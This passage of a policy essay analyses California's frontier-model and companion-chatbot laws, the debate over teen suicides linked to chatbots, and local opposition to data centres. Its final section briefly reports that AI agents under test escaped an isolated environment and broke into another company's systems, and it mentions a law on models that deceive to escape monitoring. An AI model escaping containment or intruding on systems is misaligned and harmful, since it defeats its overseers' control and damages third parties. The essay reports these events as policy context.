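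The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year.

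Hinton and Bengio supported the bill because they feared catastrophe. The legislature was more cautious in its findings, writing only that future AI "may also have the potential" to help people create such weapons. Opponents feared for the economy. Investors at Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator warned that the bill would ruin start-ups, some critics said founders could go to jail, and OpenAI said companies might leave the state. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said afterwards that the bill would have put California's position as the world's AI hub "at tremendous risk".

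The bill's text weakens several of these claims. The attorney general could bring only civil actions, because legislators had dropped an earlier clause that made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The bill covered few start-ups directly, since hardly any could spend $100 million on one training run. A firm that adapted someone else's covered model became responsible for the result only if it spent more than $10 million on the adaptation. A state agency could change the computing threshold but not the $100 million floor. Leaving California might not have helped a company either, because the bill defined developers without regard to where they were based.

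The complaint about open models, which developers publish for anyone to copy and alter, had more substance. The shutdown rule applied only to copies that the developer still controlled. But a developer also had to take reasonable care that altered copies would not cause critical harm, and nobody can recall a model after publishing it. A company such as Meta might have stopped publishing its largest models, which would have hurt start-ups that built on them. The bill also seems to contain a drafting error. Read literally, its definition of an altered copy excluded any copy that someone had fine-tuned, or trained further, for less than $10 million, and nearly all altered copies fall below that amount.

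### The veto and the expert group

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48–16 and the Senate by 30–9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill judged models by their size, which could give people "a false sense of security" because a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He was right about this gap, but less fair in writing that the bill applied stringent standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system, because the standards concerned only critical harm.

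Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, as TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reported. In *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, accused Newsom of ignoring public support. But support in polls does not show how much voters care about an issue, and few were likely to choose a governor based on this one.

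Newsom then asked a group of experts to advise on frontier models. One of its three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up. Even so, the group's June 2025 report does not clearly lean towards industry. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) quotes its finding of "unclear but growing evidence" for some risks, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The group endorsed no bill, but it recommended that companies disclose how they manage these risks and report serious incidents, and that the state protect whistleblowers and keep its thresholds up to date.

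### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Wiener based SB 53 on the report. The legislature passed it 29–8 in the Senate and 45–7 in the Assembly, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), differs from the vetoed bill as follows.

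| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish it with redactions | Kept |
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | No release | Dropped |
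| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Dropped |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Special whistleblower protection | All employees, and contractors | Staff responsible for safety risks |
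| Changes to the threshold | State agency decides every year | State agency advises the legislature |

New York and Illinois later passed similar laws. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) had expected other states to follow because Congress had tried and failed to stop states from regulating AI.

### Whether the delay helped

California had no law on frontier models for nearly two years, from the introduction of SB 1047 until SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents the result as a sensible sequence, in which the state first makes companies disclose what they know and then uses the evidence to write later rules. SB 53 also improves on SB 1047 in some details. SB 1047 set fines only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, whereas SB 53 lets the state fine a company for breaking its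 own safety plan before anyone is hurt. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, and report any model that deceives them to escape monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

The delay may instead have given opponents time to remove the strongest provisions. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB 53 Passes the Legislature* calls the law the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. It does not let the state stop a company from releasing a dangerous model if the company has published its plan and followed it. Under SB 1047, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been at least $10 million for any covered model, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

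The definition of a reportable incident became narrower too. SB 1047 covered any unrequested behaviour by a model that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, whereas SB 53 covers loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. OpenAI might therefore have had to report the July 2026 break-in by its agents under SB 1047, but it probably did not have to under SB 53 unless the agents' conduct met the test for deception.

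Newsom's reasons for the veto also count against the law he signed. He had objected to a threshold based on size, and SB 53 has one. He had called adaptability critical, but the agency that could have changed the threshold every year can now only recommend a change. SB 53's sponsors had described a version that let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, so legislators must have removed that power late. The delay produced little of the evidence he asked for, because the experts mostly recommended ways to collect it. The state's first summary of incident reports is due on 1 January 2027.

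However, the delay set regulation back less than it seems. The audits and largest fines in SB 1047 would not have started until January 2026, the month SB 53 took effect, and the biggest companies were already writing safety plans voluntarily. Without SB 53, there would realistically have been no law at all, because the 48 Assembly members who voted for SB 1047 were six short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The delay weakened the law but made it possible to pass one, and two other states have copied it. People who think companies' own safety plans are adequate will consider that a good trade.

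### Two deaths and the parents' campaign

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot character on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and urged legislators to act. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. His parents, Maria and Matthew Raine, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. OpenAI has denied responsibility. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and the lawsuits give only the families' accounts.

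State senator Steve Padilla cited the Florida death as his reason for SB 243, writing that it had made "evident just how dangerous this technology can be for children" (quoted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243*, 2025). This is an example of the availability heuristic, since one vivid case stood for a risk that nobody had measured. But some evidence supported his concern. Supporters of a stricter bill reported that nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried AI companions and that about a third of users had had negative experiences. They also cited findings that safety features work less well in long conversations, which suggests a cause that a law can address.

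The parents' influence on the vote is hard to separate from the effect of changes to the bill. The Senate first passed SB 243 by 28–5 in June 2025. The Raines' lawsuit became public on 26 August, and about two weeks later the Assembly passed the bill 59–1 and the Senate approved the final text by 33–3, a tally recorded by GovBuddy. Legislators had just read about a second death, but amendments had also weakened the bill by removing independent audits and exempting several kinds of product.

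### SB 243 and AB 1064

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to companion chatbots, which can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Companies must have a procedure to prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicide and to refer users at risk to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must state that the chatbot is artificial and suggest a break every three hours. A person harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The bill was the first law on companion chatbots with protections designed for minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

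The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends free speech and privacy online, opposed SB 243 as a restriction on speech. It objected most to a ban on techniques that encourage people to use chatbots more, which would have applied to adults as well. Legislators removed that clause but kept the suicide procedure, which EFF had called vague.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 went much further. According to AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025* (2025), a company could not offer a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, having sexual conversations or doing several other things. The attorney general could seek $25,000 for each violation, and families could sue for punitive damages. The bill's findings called letting children use poorly protected chatbots a "reckless social experiment".

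No developer can show that a language model will never produce a certain kind of sentence, so a strict reading of the bill would have kept teenagers from using these products at all. Newsom gave this reason when he vetoed it on 13 October 2025, hours after he signed SB 243. In his message, reprinted in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), he argued that young people need to learn to use AI safely and promised to work on a new bill.

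Opponents of AB 1064 made both sound and poor objections. In a letter asking for the veto, CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, pointed out that companies would have to check users' ages, which threatens everyone's privacy. It also noted that the Supreme Court had struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. But its example of a harmless product the bill might cover was a technical support chatbot, although the bill excluded systems designed solely for technical assistance. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), other critics said that chatbots would have had to give factually accurate answers. The bill's text was narrower and concerned chatbots that put agreeing with a child above accuracy or the child's safety.

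CCIA also predicted that in the worst case California would lose between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in tax revenue. It calculated this range by applying forecasts that AI will raise economic output by 1% to 15% to the state's $266 billion of tax revenue. The estimate therefore assumes that a bill about children's companion chatbots would eliminate the entire economic benefit of AI to the state. CCIA gave no probability for this outcome, so its letter is as open to Sunstein's charge of probability neglect as frightened citizens are.

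In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation*, Jim Steyer, head of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that sponsored AB 1064, blamed the veto on pressure from technology companies. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* reported that technology groups had lobbied aggressively. Lobbying and a good argument against the bill may both have influenced Newsom, and the record does not show which mattered more. Parents' grief did not secure the stricter law, although both chambers had passed it by more than two-thirds, 60–8 in the Assembly and 31–6 in the Senate. Those margins were large enough to override the veto, but the legislature has not overridden a governor in more than four decades.

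### Adam's Law and the bills in Congress

In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged the ballot measures they had each planned on children and chatbots, CalMatters (2026) reported. OpenAI's measure would largely have repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have added new bans. According to LAist, some child-safety advocates objected that Steyer had negotiated alone with a company they had been lobbying against. In KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, Bauer-Kahan welcomed the agreement but said the legislature's role had not changed.

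That same month, the state Senate voted 38–0 to widen SB 243, as Bloomberg Government's *California Senate Approves Limits on AI-Generated Sexual Content* (2026) reported. The law, which legislators had passed in memory of Garcia's son, had barred chatbots from showing minors sexual images or directly telling them to have sex. It had not barred sexual conversation in text, which was one of the main complaints in Garcia's lawsuit.

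Padilla and Bauer-Kahan then wrote SB 1119 with Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. They named it Adam's Law, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that the law replaces SB 243's rules for minors with much longer ones. Companies must assess risks before releasing a chatbot, limit children by default to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and give parents controls. They must also act on a credible and imminent threat of suicide, and independent auditors will check the companies. Most of the rules apply from July 2027.

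The new law keeps many of AB 1064's aims but drops its impossible test. Companies must take "reasonable measures" to prevent specified conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or simulating romantic interest in a child. Legislators had made a similar change to SB 1047. Penalties are lower than in AB 1064, at up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and families can sue only for actual damages. Some wording is still vague. For example, a company must prevent "excessive praise or flattery disproportionate to the context", and people will disagree about what is excessive.

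*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Adam's Law was one of 13 child-safety bills Newsom signed that day. Another, SB 867, places a four-year ban on making and selling toys containing chatbots for children under 16, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. The ban is a pause on an AI product with a set end date. It places little burden on anyone, since children have other toys and companies can use the four years to show that a chatbot toy is safe.

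Congress moved more slowly. Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. The next month, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act, which, like AB 1064, would impose a ban. It would ban AI companions for minors and go further than AB 1064 on age checks by requiring companies to verify every user's age. Newsom was still calling for federal regulation when he signed Adam's Law almost a year after the hearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

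### What grief changed

Grief rushed the children's laws less than one might expect. SB 53 and SB 243 each took 188 days from the first committee vote to the governor's signature, because both followed the legislature's yearly calendar. After Newsom's vetoes, it took twelve months to replace SB 1047 and nearly eleven to replace AB 1064. The children's bills were faster overall only because Newsom signed one of them in the first year.

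The larger difference is in how the bills changed after their vetoes. The frontier bill returned without its audits, its shutdown rule or its ban on dangerous releases. The children's bill returned with a softer test but with audits and time limits that AB 1064 had lacked. The parents kept pressing for a law after Newsom's veto. CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* describes one mother, Juliana Arnold, who had spent many hours in courtrooms and at the state Capitol after her 17-year-old daughter's death, which involved social media. Lawsuits and the threat of a ballot measure added to the pressure. Madison wanted delay so that people could think again, and in this case they still wanted the law a year later and had a better draft.

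The children's bills also passed by wider margins, though less consistently. Only four legislators voted against the final version of SB 243, compared with 25 against SB 1047. But AB 1064 had 14 opponents, almost as many as SB 53's 15, so legislators were willing to oppose a children's bill that they thought went too far. In 2026, no senator opposed the children's bill described in Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026), which passed the Senate 39–0.

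That unanimity came after very little public debate. CalMatters' *SB 1119* lists seven public discussions of the bill between April and August 2026, totaling 89 minutes. The Senate's floor discussion in May took one minute. By comparison, Cambridge's review board heard about 75 hours of testimony on gene research. Legislators also negotiate in private and read letters, so 89 minutes understates their work, but citizens could not hear arguments against the bill from anyone who had a vote. Few politicians would want to speak against a law named after a dead boy while his mother was campaigning for it. Kuran and Sunstein would call this reputational pressure, which operates whether the law is good or bad.

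Some of the objections deserved more consideration. Under Adam's Law, a company must work out the age of every user or treat all of them as children, so adults have to give up some personal information or, by default, accept a two-hour daily limit. SB 243 had avoided this by protecting only users whom a company knew to be minors, but that gave companies a reason not to find out. A coalition led by CalChamber (2026) pointed out in April that parts of the new bill seemed to apply to adults even though its title mentioned only children. Teenagers who are afraid of their parents may also stop confiding in a chatbot that might alert those parents, and some of them may have nobody else to talk to. EFF raised related concerns about a separate law on social media, warning that its broad definition of "addictive" features would amount to a ban for anyone under 16.

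Courts may take up objections that legislators passed over. By September 2025 judges had blocked two earlier California laws on children's online safety, and they would probably have blocked AB 1064 too. Parents have as much reason as companies to want precise drafting, because a law can't protect children while a court has suspended it.

Grief seems to have made AB 1064, the first strict bill, worse. It required that a chatbot be incapable of doing harm, which is what a bereaved parent wants but not something a company can guarantee. The gaps in SB 243 had a different origin, since legislators had narrowed its text after industry objected. SB 1047 had no grieving parents behind it, yet it also began with a standard that was hard to meet and ended with a drafting error. These cases suggest that strong feeling can produce an unworkable rule, but that legislators can also write one without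 it. People who still cared about the subject corrected AB 1064 over another year of work.

Companies also changed their approach. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but publicly backed Adam's Law, which it said "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools", although the law is named after a boy whose parents were suing the company. By then blocking a law had become expensive, as Meta had agreed in August to pay up to $17 billion to settle claims that its social media harmed young people. This fits Culpepper's account of business power well, since companies that cannot keep an issue quiet try to shape the law instead. Schneier and Sanders's point that costly rules can shield large companies also applies, so OpenAI's support is weak evidence that the law is harmless to business.

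The evidence needed for either law is still missing. Nobody knows how many teenagers chatbots have harmed, or how many they have helped who had no one else to talk to. From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report how often they refer users to crisis services. Those figures will show how many users in distress the companies detected, but not what happened to them afterwards.

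## Local opposition to data centres

Opponents of data centres can slow AI by holding up construction. A company that wants more computing power needs land, permits and a grid connection, and in the United States local councils, state agencies and utilities control most of these. Petitions about AI have not slowed it, and no AI company paused its work when campaigners asked in 2023. California's laws on frontier models and chatbots do not limit how much computing power a company may use.

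Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026), an analysis of satellite images, found 58 gigawatts (GW) of data centre capacity under construction in the United States, nearly as much as the 65 GW already operating. For comparison, New York City's power demand peaks at about 10 GW. Data centres also run video streaming and other online services, so only part of this capacity is for AI.

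Most opponents are not trying to slow AI. Semafor's *Data centers are wildly unpopular, poll shows* reports that, among people who told Gallup they opposed a data centre in their area, half cited the drain on resources such as water and energy, 22% cited quality of life and a fifth cited higher costs. In WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), Ohio residents gave similar reasons and also complained that officials had not been open about projects.

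### What opponents have stopped

The most quoted count of blocked and delayed projects comes from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security firm 10a Labs. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered two years and found that $18 billion of projects were blocked and $46 billion delayed. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) found that at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion were blocked or delayed in three months. The next quarter's total was 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

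These totals combine cancelled projects with delayed ones. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* (2026) described all 75 as "successfully blocked". Another tracker, Relae, counts only cancellations. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that Relae found 16 in the third quarter of 2026, worth about $64 billion, compared with seven a year earlier. Of the 16, local governments refused seven and ended four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

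Some of these projects would have failed even without local opposition. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) expects companies to build only 121 GW of the 300 GW they have announced for 2027–2030. Opposition is also one of several causes of delay. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* (2026) cites an estimate that 30–50% of the capacity due in 2026 may be late, and lists power supply and permits among the reasons. EC&M's *The Rising Challenge of Moratoriums on Data Center Construction and Industry Adaptation* (2026), written for electrical contractors, calls shortages of power and workers the main obstacles.

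Construction has hardly slowed. According to Cleanview, developers started building 8.4 GW of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, 28% less than in the record spring quarter but 55% more than a year earlier. October was the second-biggest month on record.

### Moratoria and ballot measures

More than 500 counties and municipalities restricted or banned data centres in 2026, according to ABI Research's *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026). The terms of these measures vary widely, and several places acted before anyone had proposed a project there (Data Center Watch, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, 2026). The table gives four local examples and the two states that have imposed pauses.

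| Place | Date in 2026 | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Superior, Wisconsin | June | One year, after Google proposed a data centre in a neighbouring town |
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | June | 18 months, while officials write land-use and environmental rules |
| Harpersville, Alabama | August | Six months, with no project proposed |
| Independence County, Arkansas | August | Until 2031, because of limited water |
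| New York State | July | No state environmental permits for centres of 50 megawatts (MW) or more until a study is finished |
| Texas | August and September | No new grid connections, then no environmental permits, during an audit |

Maine nearly became the first state to impose a pause. In April its legislature passed a bill that would have frozen approvals for centres of 20 MW or more until 1 November 2027 while a council studied the subject, according to LexisNexis' *Data Centers Become Public Enemy No. 1 for Some States*. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* reports that the governor vetoed the bill because it did not exempt one project with strong local support.

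New York's legislature cut a proposed three-year pause to one year before passing it in June, according to Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul's office said the bill needed more work, and in July she signed an executive order instead. She has said the related study will take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The order does not affect local permits and exempts centres used mainly for research, education, medical care or manufacturing, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. Few of the largest AI projects were planned for New York, so the order affected little of the national build-out.

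On 3 August Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had supported the industry months earlier, stopped new data centres from connecting to the state's grid and ordered an audit, according to CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race*. In September he halted environmental permits, though the state agency reportedly kept issuing some. He let permits resume on 17 November, two weeks after losing re-election, but the grid pause continued. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated him, has promised a new moratorium from 19 January until the legislature passes protections for residents.

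In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which has not become law. According to S&P Global (2026), the bill would stop companies from building or upgrading data centres until Congress passed laws on AI, including government review of products before release. S&P Global suspected the bill of "theatrics".

Voters have supported limits on data centres more consistently than legislators have. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) reports that 46 of the 47 local measures decided by 13 November went in favour of limits. Many of the measures were narrower than a full ban, although the headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) said that all ten states with measures on the November ballot had voted to ban data centres.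 Several apply only above 25 MW or last only 180 days, as The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains, and state law often protects projects that already have approval.

The industry's only win in November was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal by 325 to 105. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, reports that the proposal would have required independent review and a public hearing for future large projects of any kind, but would not have affected the data centre the town had already approved.

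An opposition group says that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). If that estimate is even roughly right, the midterm results support Culpepper's claim that business loses power when voters pay attention.

### Clarksville, Arkansas

Early in 2026 a Californian developer, Serverfarm, began building a $6.6 billion data centre beside the hospital in Clarksville, a small town in the Arkansas River Valley. The town had held several public meetings on zoning and other approvals, but Debra Hobbs, a former Republican state legislator who helped lead the opposition, said many residents learned of the project only when construction started. Their complaint reached the ballot as a question about the project's finances.

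In July the city council voted unanimously to issue up to $50 billion in bonds for equipment and up to $5 billion for land and buildings. The developer would have to repay the bonds, so the town was not lending its own money, but the arrangement cut the project's property taxes by 65% for 30 years. Opponents collected 425 signatures against each of the two ordinances, enough to force a referendum.

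During the campaign, Serverfarm had an office in town and gave the school district $150,000, or about $150 for each of the roughly 1,006 people who voted. On 1 December about 65% of voters approved the bonds, according to Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). Hobbs thought such spending had helped win people over. Aaron Pilkington, the local state representative, said residents had changed their minds after talking to neighbours, the company and officials. Both explanations may be true, and the result of the vote doesn't show how much each mattered.

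Opponents got a hearing, and they lost fairly. But the vote came after construction had begun and covered only the financing, so residents never voted on whether they wanted a data centre. Hobbs had hoped a rejection would force the company to renegotiate. She had a point about the price, since the project is supposed to create a little more than 200 permanent jobs, or one for about every $33 million invested.

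Residents of Sprigg Township, Ohio, who oppose an Amazon data centre won a vote on zoning rules but may still be unable to stop the project. They spent most of 2026 writing the rules, which voters adopted on 3 November. At the next meeting, residents asked the township's trustees for a one-year moratorium. WCPO's *Adams County data center moratorium hits trustee roadblock during raucus meeting* (2026) reports that the trustees declined to act and left by the back door while people shouted insults. Amazon's lawyers had written that day that the company was bound by contract to continue and would seek approval under the new rules, so the law may already have settled the decision that residents were angry about.

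### Polling since late 2025

Public opinion turned against data centres within a year. In September 2025, 44% of Americans said they would welcome one nearby (Fortune, 2025). The news service Heatmap found that 42% opposed one that month, rising to 51% in February 2026 and 71% in May (News Ghana, *Seven In Ten Americans Now Oppose Nearby Data Centers*). Gallup also found about 70% opposed in spring 2026, including 48% who were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*).

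Poll results depend on the wording of the question. Reuters (2026) reported in June that 57% would oppose a centre in their community and 14% would accept one; the other 29% chose neither. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) found the same month that few people felt they knew much about data centres. Opinions formed this quickly and with so little knowledge might change again, in either direction, if people heard from both sides, as they do in a deliberative poll.

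An October 2026 poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos found that about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres anywhere in the country, and that even more opposed them in their own communities (ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026)). The national question is not exactly comparable to those in the 2025 polls, which asked about nearby centres. But its result counts against the view that people object only to having data centres near them. Some opponents may be thinking about AI itself, since a third of respondents also saw a high risk that it would cause human extinction.

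### Water and electricity bills

In the June Reuters poll, 77% of respondents worried that AI would make electricity more expensive. Data centres used about 183 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than 4% of American electricity consumption, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* (2026). Whether this raises household bills depends mostly on who pays for new power plants and lines.

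Residents of the region that includes Ohio and Virginia have good evidence for their complaint that data centres raise electricity costs. PJM, the organisation that runs the grid there, holds auctions to pay power plants for being available, and customers bear the cost. For the year from June 2025, that cost was $14.7 billion. PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the auction without data centres and attributed $9.3 billion to them. Some of that was for centres that companies expected to build but had not yet built.

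Data centres do not raise electricity bills everywhere. In 2025 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that, between 2019 and 2024, electricity prices tended to fall after inflation in the states where demand grew fastest. When a grid has spare capacity, a large new customer shares the fixed costs with everyone else. This benefit disappears once the region has to build expensive plants. Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that data centres had so far paid their share of costs, but estimated that growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040. A moratorium would not affect other causes of higher bills, such as storm damage, gas prices and the replacement of old lines.

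Fears about data centres' water use are better founded in some places than they are nationally. The Berkeley laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, roughly 0.1% of what public water systems withdraw in a year. The power plants that supplied them consumed about twelve times as much. Virginia's auditors found that most centres there used no more water than a large office building. But in The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021, and the city went to court to keep that figure from a newspaper before eventually releasing it. Residents are therefore right to demand figures for their own site, even if national averages are reassuring.

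A local ban keeps a data centre's noise, traffic and water use out of a town. One Kansas measure targets water use directly by banning for ten years any centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons a day. But a town that refuses a data centre gets little relief on its electricity bill if the company builds elsewhere on the same regional grid. Rules on who pays address that complaint better. From January, Virginia will require large users to commit to 14 years and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. Rystad Energy expects such rules to have more lasting effects than moratoria.

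### When a measure mainly affects something else

Estimates of how far the opposition could slow AI differ because some analysts count every announced project and others only those they expect companies to finish. Cleanview calculates that nine states whose governors or governors-elect have imposed or promised a pause hold 41% of planned capacity. Rystad Energy counts only the projects it considers likely, of which only 16% still need approval. It expects a Texas pause that lasts until September 2027 to delay about 3 GW. If the pauses continued for another year, the country would have about 170 GW at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW. At the rate of building Rystad forecasts, about 30 GW a year, that is a delay of roughly three months. The 2023 letter asked for a pause twice as long, and a national moratorium would slow construction far more than the state pauses.

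Side effects do not make a vote illegitimate. A town that refuses a quarry makes stone slightly more expensive for builders elsewhere, but it is not expected to consult them. The problem arises when hundreds of towns refuse data centres, because together they could set a national AI policy that no legislature has debated and for which the only recorded arguments are about noise and water.

Such a policy would do poorly on several of the five questions. Officials at a zoning hearing have no reason to call a patient who hopes for a new medicine, or a researcher who thinks advanced AI could escape human control, so they hear neither side of the argument about AI. The policy is also poorly targeted at AI risk. A 25 MW cap applies equally to centres that train frontier models and centres that store photographs, and existing centres could still do either.

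The mismatch also affects when a pause ends. A pause that a county adopted to protect its water ought to end when the water is safe, whatever researchers have learned about AI. Safety campaigners who welcome the opposition because it slows AI development are relying on people whose complaints companies can settle with cheaper electricity or donations to schools. In October Trump suggested that developers pay communities a "dividend", according to Freedom Bunker's *Texas Governor-Elect Wants Data Center Pause; White House Says ‘Communities’ Should Decide* (2026). If such payments ended the opposition, building would resume with the dangers of AI unchanged.

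The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill avoids this problem by making AI legislation the condition for lifting the pause. But it creates the reverse problem for supporters who only want lower electricity bills, because the pause would continue even if their utility cut their bills as much as they wanted.

The pauses may also benefit companies that supporters of the pauses dislike. The National Law Review notes that limits on new centres reduce competition for existing ones, whose owners may be able to charge higher rents. ABI Research expects investment to concentrate in the largest technology companies, which can afford their own power plants. A start-up that rents computing power would lose more than Google.

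### Local consent and building elsewhere

Defenders of local control reply that people may decide what happens to their land, water and power lines without first settling what AI will do to the world. Hinojosa says communities need "a seat at the table" and must be able to walk away from it. Capital B connects this demand to a longer struggle by Black activists for protection from pollution and a say in whether polluting facilities come to their neighbourhoods. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, reportedly also said communities should decide.

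This argument is persuasive, and it resolves much of the worry about mixed motives, since consent would mean little if people could refuse only for reasons that experts approved. But it supports less than some campaigners want, because it also allows a town to accept a data centre, as Clarksville did. Statewide and national moratoria override such towns, which was the reason Maine's governor gave for her veto. People must also know what they are consenting to, so the argument is as strong an objection to secret negotiations as to building without a vote.

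A more practical objection is that construction may move elsewhere. *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval* (Doan, Ford and Eckhouse) quotes the analyst Gordon Johnson, who expects Texas projects that have neither power nor permits to go to "Louisiana, Oklahoma or nowhere". ABI Research expects large training centres to move to remote sites with their own power plants, to federal land, and to the Nordic countries, Canada and the Gulf.

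When a data centre moves elsewhere, residents who objected to its noise have succeeded. The move changes little for someone worried about AI, because a dangerous system trained in the Gulf is as dangerous as one trained in Texas. It may even be worse for consent, since residents near a centre on federal land or in a Gulf monarchy have less power to refuse it than Ohio voters had. Still, companies lose time when they move, and some projects will never be built, which is Johnson's third outcome. Local opposition can therefore slow the growth of computing power somewhat, but it has no influence over what companies do with the computing power they already have.

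## The alarm of September 2026

In September 2026 Americans argued about the AI systems themselves, whereas most opponents of data centres objected to noise, water use and electricity bills. The argument came after AI agents broke out of a test in July and a researcher resigned on 8 September. The resignation drew far more attention than the breakout, although people could learn more about AI from the breakout. Critics take this difference in attention as a sign of panic.

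### From the breach to the "hoax"

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Avcioglu (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the breach on 21 July. Hugging Face had already described the attack on its blog, without knowing whose agents were responsible. Henrys reported in *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'* that Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for mandatory independent tests and for companies to disclose such incidents.

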